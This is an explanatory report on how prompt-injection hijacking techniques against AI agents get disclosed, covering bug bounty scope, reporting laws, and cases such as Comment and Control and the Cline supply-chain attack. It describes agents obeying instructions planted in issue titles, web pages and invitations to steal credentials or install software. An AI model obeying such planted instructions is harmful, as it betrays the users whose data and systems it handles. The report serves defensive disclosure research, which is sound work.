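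Some bug bounty contracts make it unclear whether someone who finds a technique that affects several companies may tell more than one of them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write about this problem for jailbreaks, but it also applies to hijacking techniques. Anthropic's programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 explicitly allows finders to tell other companies. Anyone planning to tell several companies should check the terms before submitting the first report.

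Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute can compare attacks across competing companies' models. Telling them is useful when a finder doesn't know which models are vulnerable, but the institutes can't retrain a company's model or change its filters.

In July 2026 the US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle, which is another possible route. Under the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The launch announcement (White House, 2026) also covers software and networks, and doesn't mention weaknesses in AI models. Product-level flaws such as those behind EchoLeak would fit this scope better than a tendency learned in training.

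When Gold Eagle launched, the government hadn't said who would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but that Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Someone who finds a technique that works on many models would reasonably want to know how Gold Eagle protects data before reporting the technique to it.

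| Recipient | What it can do with a transferable technique | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An affected AI company | Repair its own models and products | May not tell competitors |
| CERT/CC | Contact several vendors and coordinate dates | Little known among AI researchers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Help member companies share attacks | Covers only its members |
| CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute | Test models from different companies | Can't repair them |
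| Gold Eagle | Coordinate software flaws and patches | No stated role for model-level weaknesses |

A finder could report the technique to CERT/CC and to the companies whose models it worked on, all on the same day. Those companies could start work immediately while CERT/CC looked for other affected companies. If the finder told one company first and waited for its reply, the remaining companies would have less time before publication.

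### Models that anyone can download

Telling the maker of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, protects fewer people than telling a company that runs its own model. The maker can't fix the copies people already have, and it may not know who runs them.

It is often better to start with hosting services, which run open-weight models for many customers and can put a new filter in front of a model without changing its weights. Model hubs, the sites from which people download weights, could add a warning to the model's page. Longpre and Appel list both as recipients for the proposed centre. People who have already downloaded the model and run it on their own computers will probably hear about the technique only from a public announcement.

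These users may need help more than most. Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, was the most vulnerable in the transfer test. The attacks succeeded 35% of the time against the ordinary version of Kimi K2, which is also open-weight, and 30% of the time against a version that reasons before acting. Switching to the reasoning version might help a little, but one comparison isn't strong evidence, and the model would still be easy to hijack.

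The Arena's 95 published attacks on Qwen show how easily users of open models can get less protection than customers of closed ones. The organisers checked that none of the attacks worked on a closed model, but people running Qwen remained exposed, and some of the attacks may work on other open models. Publication also gave everyone running Qwen material for testing their own defences, which would have been hard to share with them all privately, though the benefit depends on how many of them used it.

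A short embargo still makes sense for open-weight models if hosting services can use the time to install filters. Once the filters are in place, waiting longer helps mainly if the maker is about to release a more resistant version and users are likely to switch to it.

### What the law requires

Reporting laws apply mainly to companies, and most apply only after something has gone wrong. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers hardware and software sold in the EU, sets the strictest new deadlines. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a vulnerability in a product or when a severe incident affects a product's security.

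According to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an incident or actively exploited vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, the final report is due within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available. Organisations that support open-source software have similar duties to the extent that they help develop it.

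A researcher's private demonstration doesn't trigger these duties. The Act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the vulnerability without the system owner's permission, according to the definition quoted in *CRA Reporting* (Brombach, 2026). An attack on a simulated inbox in a competition wouldn't qualify. If a criminal used the same technique on a real customer of a covered product, the manufacturer would have to send the early warning within 24 hours of learning about it.

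It is less clear whether the Act covers agents that run on a company's own servers. According to DLA Piper (2026), the Act may exclude pure online services, which customers use without installing anything, but it does cover remote processing that is essential to a product's core functions. A coding agent that users install on their computers could therefore fall under the Act even if its model runs elsewhere, while an assistant available only through a website might not. DLA Piper was writing before the European Commission published its guidance on the Act in July 2026, so a company needs to check its product against that guidance.

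The timetable also fits model-level weaknesses poorly. A company that retrains a filter makes the technique less successful but may not remove the weakness. It would have to decide whether the retraining counts as a corrective measure and starts the 14-day period for the final report.

Under the Act, the national response team that receives a report passes it to the teams in other EU countries where the product is available, and ENISA receives it too. The authorities can delay this sharing in exceptional circumstances. Governments learn about an attack on one company's product this way, but other model makers still need to be told that the technique may work on their models.

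AI-specific laws mainly cover more serious harm. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the same Act, makers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. In California, SB 53 gives developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A hijacked assistant that hides one email about a deadline would rarely meet these thresholds, but the same technique used against a hospital's agent might.

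China's rules apply earlier and restrict finders as well as companies. Under its 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities in network products, a manufacturer must report a vulnerability in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if nobody has exploited it. Finders generally can't publish the details before the manufacturer has a fix. If they think they need to publish earlier, they must first assess this with the manufacturer and inform the authorities. The regulations also prohibit publishing programs designed to exploit the vulnerability.

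The regulations concern network products, and it is unclear how far the authorities would apply them to a tendency a model has learned. If they do apply, a finder who tells a Chinese company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek should expect the Chinese government to have the details within two days. That is a reason to consider when to tell these companies, but not telling them at all would leave their users exposed. Western finders also share techniques with governments, as the Arena's organisers did.

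A finder in China has fewer options, because Chinese regulations prohibit giving details of an unpublished vulnerability to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer. The finder could tell Anthropic about a weakness in Claude, but couldn't give CERT/CC the same details to help it look for other vulnerable models.

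## Do bug bounties and private reports protect the users of agents?

A private report protects users only if the company acts on it, by fixing the product or telling users how to protect themselves. A bug bounty makes the company more likely to receive the report but doesn't oblige it to act.

### What a bounty changes for the finder

Someone who finds a hijacking technique can report it, publish it, sell it or do nothing. A bounty makes reporting more attractive, but how much more depends on how likely the finder is to be paid. If a company offers 5,000 dollars and the finder expects it to accept one such report in five, the expected reward is 1,000 dollars.

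That chance depends largely on the programme's scope, meaning the products and kinds of weakness the company will pay for. Finders who work for the money will avoid anything out of scope, but attackers will still target it.

Bug bounties usually pay more for more severe flaws, and many companies rate severity with CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10. Paying by severity gives the finder a reason to demonstrate the worst thing an attack could do. That demonstration is useful evidence for the company, but it is also more dangerous if it leaks.

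A company may also pay on condition that the finder keeps quiet. If the condition lasts until the company releases a fix, and it never does, the finder has to choose between the money and warning users. An agreed end date avoids this problem. The finder also has less reason to accept the condition when the bounty is small.

### The case against a private market

In the early 2000s, companies such as iDefense began buying details of software flaws from finders and passing them to paying subscribers. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (2005), Kannan and Telang compared this business with CERT, which paid finders nothing and warned everyone. They concluded that an unregulated market is almost always worse for society than no market.

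But the buyer profits when people without a subscription are in danger. In the model, a user who would lose $L$ in an attack subscribes if $LK>p$, where $K$ is the probability that the subscription prevents an attack and $p$ is the fee.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the buyer learns of a flaw before attackers do, and that attackers would later find a fifth of those flaws on their own. If the buyer keeps the flaw from the public, a subscription prevents an attack 10% of the time. At a fee of 1,000 dollars, only users who could lose more than 10,000 dollars will subscribe. If the buyer warns its subscribers and then leaks the flaw, attackers can use it against everyone else, so a subscription prevents an attack 50% of the time, and anyone who could lose more than 2,000 dollars will subscribe.

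A buyer that doesn't leak the flaws it buys does less harm. But even then, Kannan and Telang found that the unpaid system works better if volunteers would have found enough of the flaws without payment. The best arrangement in their model is a public body that pays finders and warns everyone. Payment helps because it makes finders search harder, which leaves attackers with less to gain from searching themselves.

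The evidence for the benefits of payment is better than the evidence for the danger of leaks. Research cited in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) found that bounties increase the number of reports, often at a lower cost than a company's own security work. Leaks are harder to study because a company that leaked on purpose would hide it. The model is also a one-off game, whereas in reality a buyer caught leaking would probably lose both its finders and its subscribers.

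An AI company that pays people to report flaws in its own products has no subscribers, so it has no reason to leak the flaws to frighten them. Like the public body in the model, it pays finders, but it might not warn anyone about the flaws because it has a reason to avoid bad publicity.

### Which weaknesses AI companies accept

Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products, drawn from lists by the market research firm Gartner. As of August 2025, 40% of the companies ran a bounty programme, 16% had a policy for accepting reports but didn't pay for them, and 8% gave only a contact address or similar channel. The other 36% offered no public way to report a flaw.

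Only 48 companies mentioned AI weaknesses in their policies. The table shows how often those policies explicitly included or excluded some of them.

| Weakness | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

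Ten policies included prompt injection, so at most ten companies, fewer than 4% of the sample, explicitly invited reports of it. But a policy that doesn't mention such flaws doesn't always rule out reports of them. Cursor, an AI code editor, has fixed hijacking flaws even though its policy didn't mention AI weaknesses.

Companies are more likely to accept a report of a weakness when their policy defines the weakness by the security rule it breaks, such as the rule against accessing data without permission, than when the policy names a type of attack, such as jailbreaking, or a harm, such as false output. One policy covers a model's output only if it changes the victim's account or data. The email that made an assistant mark a deadline message as read would meet that test. A finder should therefore report what the hijacked agent did without authorisation as well as the technique, although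 the company may then block only that action.

Some of the reasons companies gave for excluding AI vulnerabilities are weaker for hijacking than for jailbreaking. Google excluded jailbreaks partly because they affect only the user's own session, but a hijacking lets a stranger influence that session. Eight companies wanted more evidence of impact, and seven described the problem as expected behaviour. An agent may well be expected to read an email, but that doesn't make it acceptable for the sender to control the agent.

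Five companies excluded weaknesses that they couldn't reliably reproduce. If a hijacking works one time in ten, a company that tries it three times has a 73% chance of seeing it fail every time, while an attacker who sends it to 1,000 agents can expect to hijack about 100. Companies would do better to judge reports by success rates over many attempts.

OpenAI objected that weaknesses in a model are not separate faults that it can fix directly. That is often true, but a company can still use a report of a weakness to train its next model, and its customers can reduce their agents' permissions. The objection is therefore a better argument against promising a patch than against paying for the report.

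Of the 33 bounty programmes that published rewards for AI weaknesses, 20 paid the same for these as for other flaws. Nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

The largest AI companies handled reports differently. Anthropic invited reports about the safety of its models, Google had a separate programme for abuse of its products, and Microsoft published its own severity ratings for AI weaknesses. OpenAI sent reports about its models to a separate channel that didn't pay. Such terms change often, so a finder needs to read the current version before starting a test. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes to 46 companies' policies between 2018 and August 2025, with Microsoft making the most.

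### Legal protection for testers

Testing another company's agent can look like an attack, so some companies offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the programme's rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour clause in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others. About one in five of the 264 companies had such a clause, counting those with no policy at all.

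A company's promise not to act against researchers binds only that company. An agent often works across several companies' services, so a test of an Anthropic agent that runs on GitHub may need to satisfy both companies' rules. Neither company can waive the other's right to sue or stop a prosecutor from bringing a case.

The rules can also be hard to interpret. One policy prohibited anything that could harm the company's language models, and it isn't obvious whether planting an instruction as a test would count. Of the policies that didn't mention AI but did require legal compliance, three-quarters named no specific law. They typically required researchers to obey all applicable laws, which is little help in working out whether a test is legal. Some programmes also exclude people in certain countries, for example because of export controls.

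Researchers can reduce the risk by using their own accounts and invented data, so the test exposes nobody else's information. But someone who is still unsure may not test the agent, or may not report what they found. Either way, the company doesn't hear about a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

### Rehberger's month of AI bugs

In August 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger published 29 posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, mostly about hijacking AI coding agents. The list in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* includes products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub. Halfway through the month, Willison (2025) wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that vendors had failed to fix an alarming number of the flaws within the 90 or 120 days they had been given. In most of these cases, it seemed a fix would have made the product much less useful.

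Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes an attack on Devin, a software engineering agent from the company Cognition. Rehberger planted instructions on a web page that led Devin to download and run malware, which gave him control of the machine Devin was using. He reported this to Cognition on 6 April 2025. Cognition acknowledged the report within days but didn't answer his later questions about a fix or a joint publication date. He published the attack more than 120 days after reporting it.

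The post also told customers to keep sensitive data and important infrastructure away from Devin, advice they could have followed in April. The four months of secrecy kept the demonstration from attackers, but there is no sign that Cognition used the time to fix the flaw.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, fixed the flaws Rehberger found in its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, but reporting them was awkward. According to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*, AWS had no public bounty programme, so Rehberger reported one flaw to an email address he found on the project's GitHub page. AWS then asked him to use HackerOne, a website that handles security reports for many companies, although AWS's AI products weren't yet in scope there. He had first reported the flaw on 5 July, and AWS told him it was resolved as of 8 August. AWS also said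 it wouldn't publish an advisory or issue a CVE.

On 7 October, AWS published an advisory after all, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), which listed the affected versions but still had no CVE. AWS had released the first fix on 17 July, so anyone still using an older version waited another 82 days for this warning. The advisory refers to Rehberger's posts by name, which suggests that AWS might not have published it without them.

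Other companies did issue CVEs for flaws in the series, including those in GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Cursor. The Copilot flaw let an attacker run commands on the user's computer. Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer* describes a flaw with the same effect, which AWS patched without issuing a CVE. The harm an attacker could do therefore can't explain why only one of the two flaws got a CVE. *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), a later paper on the series, reports that vendors' responses ranged from quick fixes with CVEs to no fix.

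Rehberger chose which products to test, so his results can't show how often private reporting fails. Private reporting sometimes works very well. According to CyberScoop, the research group AimLabs reported another hijacking flaw to Cursor in July 2025, and Cursor released a patch one day later. AimLabs published the details about a month after that.

The same company can respond very differently to another report. Mindgard, a security company, reported a different flaw to Cursor in December 2025. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* says Cursor responded publicly only after Mindgard published the details, more than six months after the report. Cursor regarded the problem as partly the user's responsibility, but Mindgard thought the software should prevent it. This is Mindgard's own account, and Mindgard has an interest in making the problem look serious.

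### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published a technique he called "Comment and Control", which worked against agents from three companies. The agents ran on GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically after events in a code repository, such as a proposed change. Guan put instructions in the title of a proposed change or in a public bug report. The agent read them, collected passwords and access keys from the machine it was running on, and posted what it found on GitHub.

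*Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (Guan, 2026) gives the amounts the companies paid. The dates in the table come from *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026), and the source for Google's change is SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

| Product | Payment | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | 100 dollars, November 2025 | Blocked one command and added a warning to the documentation |
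| Google's Gemini CLI Action | 1,337 dollars | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub's Copilot Agent | 500 dollars, March 2026 | Looked into further restrictions |

Guan first reported the technique to Anthropic in October 2025, demonstrating it with a harmless command. Anthropic asked whether it could also steal credentials, and he showed that it could. The company raised the flaw's severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, within the critical range, and paid him $100.

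Anthropic's bounty programme treats flaws in agent software separately from flaws in the safety of its models, according to *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. That may partly explain why a flaw with such a high rating earned so little. Willison reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had paid 5,000 dollars for a flaw in ChatGPT, and he thought even that was a bit low. But that flaw was in the web sandbox and wasn't a hijacking, so the payment doesn't show what OpenAI would have paid Guan.

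Guan then worked with researchers at Johns Hopkins University to test the other two agents. GitHub closed their report, calling the problem a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had designed it to prevent this kind of exposure. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. It still described the problem as an architectural limitation, but said the report had "sparked some great internal discussions".

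Anthropic explained that it hadn't designed its tool to withstand prompt injection. According to the updated documentation, users should run the tool only on changes they trust, and a maintainer should approve outside contributions before the agent processes them. This is a useful workaround, but people use the tool to look for security problems in proposed changes, and changes from strangers most need checking.

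Some users of these agents were not exposed. By default, GitHub withholds a repository's credentials when a stranger proposes a change from their own copy of the code, though some repositories override this. The Copilot attack worked only if someone assigned the bug report to the agent, but that person couldn't see the hidden instructions.

The repairs were limited too. Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool should still work in principle with a different payload, although he hadn't tried to fully bypass the fix. Google's agent had the same tools as before.

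None of the three companies published an advisory or issued a CVE, and none answered Lyons's questions. Anthropic had known about the technique for about six months when Guan told the public, and GitHub had known since March at the latest. His post was probably the first warning for users who hadn't reread the documentation.

### Why users need an advisory

A security advisory tells users which versions of a product have a flaw and what to do about it. If the flaw also has a CVE, scanning software can look for it automatically. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* points out that without either, scanners won't flag the vulnerable versions and security teams have nothing to track.

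If a vendor patches an agent without publishing an advisory, some users may remain exposed because they deliberately stay on one version, so that an update can't unexpectedly break their software. Guan told Lyons that he knew some users were still on a vulnerable version of one agent. Suppose 1,000 teams use an agent and 300 of them stay on an old version. The patch alone protects the other 700. If an advisory persuaded half of the 300 to update, it would protect another 150.

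Updating may not be enough for users who were already attacked. A new version of the agent doesn't cancel a stolen access key, so users also need to be told to check for signs of theft and replace their keys. That is a reason to publish an advisory even when the agent runs on the company's own servers and every customer gets the fix at once.

Anthropic's fix was a public change to the tool's code, so attackers watching the repository could already see which command it blocked. Keeping quiet in that situation hides the flaw mainly from users who don't read code changes. An advisory also alerts attackers, which is a reason not to publish one, but it needn't include the payload. It could simply tell users to remove credentials and tools that the agent doesn't need.

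Guan had a similar complaint about Claude Code itself. Its network sandbox is supposed to stop the agent from connecting to unapproved websites, but he found a way around it that a hijacker could have used to send out stolen data. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*, Anthropic says that it found the flaw itself and released the fix on 31 March 2026, three days before Guan reported it. By that account, the company didn't need his report to protect users who updated. But it issued no CVE, and according to Guan it didn't mention the flaw in the release notes either, so users had no way to know that the sandbox had been unreliable since October 2025.

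A CVE can also fail to reach affected users. Another researcher had found an earlier flaw in the same sandbox, in which a setting meant to block all outgoing connections allowed all of them. Anthropic fixed the flaw in November 2025 and it received a CVE, but the CVE named a software library inside Claude Code. Guan objected that most Claude Code users had never heard of that library.

Companies can issue CVEs for hijacking when they choose to. In June 2026 AWS published *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958*, about flaws in the software behind Amazon Q Developer. One let an attacker run commands if a user opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it. In August AWS published *CVE-2026-18655*, which has "via Prompt Injection" in its title. A tool for AI assistants didn't properly restrict which servers it connected to, so an attacker could obtain a user's credentials. A year earlier, AWS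 had declined to issue a CVE for the flaws Rehberger reported.

These CVEs cover faults in the software around the model, which AWS could fix in a numbered version. If the weakness is in the model itself, there may be no safe version to recommend, but the company can still publish an advisory explaining how to limit the damage.

Researchers soon found more problems of the same kind. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) described a flaw in Claude Code's integration with GitHub Actions that could have compromised any repository using it, including Anthropic's own. Microsoft also found that the integration could expose credentials when it processed untrusted text. The integration is a different product from the review tool that Guan hijacked, but a prominent warning in November 2025 might have led some users to check what their other agents could access.

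A finder can ask the company for an advisory when agreeing on a publication date, before accepting a bounty that might limit what they can say. If the company refuses, the finder can ask CERT/CC for a CVE and publish the affected versions and a workaround, but not the technique.

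## Do attackers use published hijacking techniques?

Companies and the people who find hijacking techniques keep them private because they expect attackers to copy them. The best-documented case of copying happened in January 2026, when someone hijacked an agent run by Cline, which makes an AI coding tool. The attacker seems to have taken the method from a researcher's public test, 12 days before the researcher published it. Attackers have also planted instructions on many websites, but most are simple enough to write without reading security research.

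### Instructions planted on websites

In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for hijacking attempts in Common Crawl, an archive that takes a snapshot of 2 to 3 billion web pages each month. The researchers looked for phrases typical of such attempts, used the Gemini model to judge the purpose of each suspicious passage, and checked the results by hand.

Most of the passages found were harmless. Many were examples in research papers and articles about security. Some website owners were playing pranks or asking AI systems to stay away, and some businesses told assistants to recommend them over their competitors. A few passages were attempts to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were mostly crude experiments.

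The number of malicious passages rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't publish the counts. Chance could easily explain a rise from 25 to 33, but not one from 2,500 to 3,300. The archive also leaves out most social media and all private email, so the search would have missed an attack like the one on the deadline email.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described 12 live cases in March 2026. One page advertised "military glasses" and contained 24 hidden instructions telling automated ad checkers to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a real ad checker.

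Unit 42 rates an instruction's severity by its intended effect, regardless of whether it is likely to work. It classified 14.2% of the instructions it found as data destruction, which it considers critical. One example is a hidden comment on a website instructing an AI to delete its database. It would work only if the agent reading the comment had a database, had permission to delete it and followed the instruction.

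Other security companies have collected smaller sets of examples. *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani) reports what Forcepoint found on live sites. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that Zscaler found, one a payment scam disguised as software documentation and the other a fake cryptocurrency service. The attackers had raised their pages' search rankings, which made agents more likely to find them.

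Some ordinary businesses plant instructions too. Microsoft (2026) found companies using links that open an assistant with a prompt already filled in. A visitor who clicks "Summarize with AI" may also be telling the assistant to favour that company in later conversations. The count in the table comes from Search Engine Journal's *Microsoft: ‘Summarize With AI’ Buttons Used To Poison AI Recommendations*.

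| Source | What it counted | Out of how many | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Malicious passages on public web pages | 2–3 billion pages a month | Up 32% in three months |
| Unit 42 | Pages with planted instructions | Total not given | 12 cases described |
| Sewani | Payloads on live websites | – | 10 |
| Search Engine Journal | Prompts hidden behind summary buttons | – | More than 50, from 31 companies |

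All the companies behind these figures sell security products, so they benefit when customers worry about hijacking. Google and Microsoft also sell AI agents, which gives them a reason to reassure people.

None of the figures measures how many victims there were. An attack succeeds only if an agent visits the page, obeys the instruction and is able to carry it out. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, Sewani said that a browser assistant that can only summarise pages is low-risk.

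### The fivefold rise

*The data and trends shaping the 2026 AI threat landscape*, a web page where the security company Check Point promotes its annual report, has the headline "Indirect Prompt Injections Rose Fivefold In 3 Months".

Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) describes a fivefold rise between March and May 2026 in detections of "longer malicious payloads", which approached 1% of observed prompts in May. Check Point inferred that hijacking was becoming more important, because it considers long payloads more typical of attacks delivered through documents or agents, but it didn't count hijackings directly. By August, *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (SmarterArticles, 2026) was describing this as a fivefold rise in detections of indirect prompt injection, without mentioning payload length.

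A long malicious prompt can also be a jailbreak that a user pasted in. False alarms can easily distort a share below 1%. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless prompt in 200 would produce about half of the May figure. If Check Point's customers started giving their AI tools longer documents that spring, long false alarms would probably have become more common.

Google's 32% rise is better evidence of a trend because Google repeated its search on older snapshots of the web. Improved detection is unlikely to explain that rise, but it could explain some of the rise Check Point found. The two companies looked at different material in different months, so both figures could be right.

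### Tools for sale

Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes hijacking tools advertised on criminal forums in 2026, with subscriptions starting at about 150 dollars a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Calendar invitations are useful to attackers because some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant may read one that the user hasn't opened.

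Proofpoint saw advertisements and samples of the tools' output, which doesn't show that anyone used the tools successfully. The sellers have as much reason to exaggerate as security companies do. At least one sample is a crude PDF with an instruction to send out every spreadsheet, in a part of the file that an agent might never process.

Proofpoint sells email security, but it acknowledges that most reporting on hijacking still comes from research rather than attacks. It suspects that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well.

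One of the tools hides text by giving it the same colour as the background, as researchers had predicted attackers would. Its developers may have copied the idea from the research, but web spammers used white text on white pages to fool search engines long before AI agents existed.

Criminals have also tried to mislead AI systems that look for threats. In May 2026 Check Point Research reported phishing emails that used invisible text to try to get past AI filters. BusinessGhana's *AI Evasion The Next Frontier of Malware Techniques* describes the first documented malware containing a message meant to persuade an AI tool that the malware was harmless, though the message didn't work.

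### How someone copied an attack on Cline

Cline develops its coding tool publicly on GitHub, where anyone can file a bug report. In December 2025 it set up an agent running on Claude to read and sort them. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains how an instruction in the title of a report could make this agent install an attacker's software. The attacker could then tamper with stored files that Cline used in its nightly releases and steal the keys needed to publish new versions of the tool.

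The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this to Cline privately and tested it on a public copy of the repository, where anyone could read his test attacks. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from archived GitHub records.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 January | Khan reports the flaw to Cline |
| 2 January | Khan's tests appear in his public copy |
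| 28 January | An unknown person attacks Cline's real repository |
| 9 February | Khan publishes, and Cline fixes the flaw about 30 minutes later |
| 17 February | Someone uses a stolen key to release an altered version of Cline |

The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users hadn't asked for. Rescana's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026) reports that the altered version was available for about eight hours and had around 4,000 downloads. Some of those downloads may have come from automated systems, so there may have been fewer than 4,000 victims. According to the AI Incident Database, Cline found no evidence that the attack had exposed user data.

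The hijacking came 26 days after Khan's tests became visible and before Khan's post, so the post did not prompt it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) can give the impression that the post caused the attack, because it describes a disclosure followed eight days later by exploitation. The hijacking's wording closely matched the tests, including an invented name for the software the agent should install. A matching technique alone could be a coincidence, but the matching name makes it very likely that the attacker had seen the tests.

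The attacker might still have found the flaw without Khan. Bargury thinks the attacker was a bug hunter, partly because a day earlier they had used a different method to attack a test repository belonging to the company New Relic. Other public work would have helped too, since the security company Aikido had described the same kind of vulnerable setup in December. Khan had also released a tool that automates tampering with the stored files, and he suspects the attacker used it. Nobody can tell how much time the attacker saved by copying Khan's tests.

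Khan's post got the flaw fixed after Cline had ignored him for 39 days. It may also have led the attacker to use the stolen key before it stopped working. Cline could have prevented the attack by cancelling the key promptly, but it deleted the wrong one. On 10 February, an anonymous person told Khan that the stolen keys still worked, and he passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied that it had replaced them all, but it had not replaced the one the attacker used a week later.

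Khan's unintended disclosure therefore probably helped the attacker more than his post did. A finder can avoid the same mistake by testing in a private repository.

### Did publication cause the other attacks?

The best evidence that attackers rarely copied published techniques comes from Google, whose researchers saw no significant use of the data-theft prompts that other researchers had published in 2025. They concluded that attackers had not yet used this research at scale. But they had searched for well-known phrases, so they could have missed an attacker who reworded a published prompt. Their search also ended in February 2026.

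A search of web pages would miss some techniques. In April 2025 the company Invariant Labs published working code for an attack in which a malicious add-on made an agent send out a user's WhatsApp messages. The add-on's description contained the instructions, so anyone looking for copies of the attack would have to search add-ons.

Similar wording on unrelated websites can be a sign of copying. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that Forcepoint found shared templates on several sites and took them as a sign of organised tooling, while Google found no sophisticated coordinated campaigns. Shared templates suggest a common source, but that source may not be published research. Google's researchers found one elaborate prompt that seemed to come from software for improving search rankings.

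The code of the scam page for military glasses labels the hidden instructions by layer and method, as if someone had worked through a list. The list could have come from a security article, but a chatbot could also have written it.

Common phrases, such as a request to ignore earlier instructions, are now too widespread to trace to a source. An invented name, like the one in the Cline attack, is much better evidence of copying. Researchers could make copying easier to detect by putting a distinctive, harmless phrase in each example they publish and searching for it later. They would have to exclude articles that quoted the example.

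People also invent the same techniques independently. Aonan Guan privately reported his "Comment and Control" attack to Anthropic in October 2025. Two months later, Aikido published a very similar way to steal credentials through agents on GitHub, which it had demonstrated on Google's repository. Guan's report was still private, so Aikido presumably didn't copy it. By the time Guan published in April 2026, most of the idea had been public for four months and someone had already attacked Cline.

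Attackers may also sometimes be ahead of researchers. Before Unit 42 found the page for military glasses, it had seen no report of a real attack on an ad checker. It considered some of the attackers' techniques new to web-based hijacking, but their basic methods of hiding text were already well known.

Counts of detected attacks can rise for reasons other than copying or invention. When more businesses use agents, attackers have more to gain and security companies see more traffic. Better detectors also find attacks that earlier ones missed. If a security company's customers gave agents 2.5 times as many documents, and its detector caught twice as large a share of the attacks, detections would rise fivefold with no change in how likely each document was to contain an attack.

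If copying published techniques were the main cause, a technique should become more common soon after it is published, while others stay roughly level. If the main cause were the growing use of agents, most techniques should become more common together. The companies' published figures don't track individual techniques over time, so they can't show which cause is the main one.

### How much does publication help an attacker?

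AI has made software exploits easier to write, and attackers now exploit some new flaws within hours of publication, according to a daily.dev summary of Check Point's research. A hijacking payload can be even easier to write. In Unit 42's data, 85.2% of attempts to get around a model's safeguards relied on persuasion, such as a false claim of authority, and 37.8% of the instructions were visible to human readers.

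If anyone can write a payload, it is harder to know whether publication matters, because more people can use a published technique but they are also more likely to think of it themselves. Attackers also have plenty of techniques to choose from already, so a new one that is no better adds little. CrowdStrike says in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that it tracks more than 150, including attacks that users type themselves. In July 2026, four research teams published four ways to attack agents in about ten days, according to Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026).

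A tested payload saves an attacker more work against a strong model than against a weaker one. Going by the results of Gray Swan's competition, someone who copied a working attack on Claude Opus 4.5 would need about two attempts to succeed, while finding a new one would take about 200. Copying saves much less work against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because finding a new attack takes only about 12 attempts.

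The harder a model is to hijack, the more trial and error an attacker saves by copying a published payload, at least until the company blocks it. But attackers can automate much of that trial and error. SmarterArticles describes how researchers at the security company Cymulate got Claude to explain why an attack on it had failed and to suggest improvements. As models get better at refining attacks, copying a payload will save less effort.

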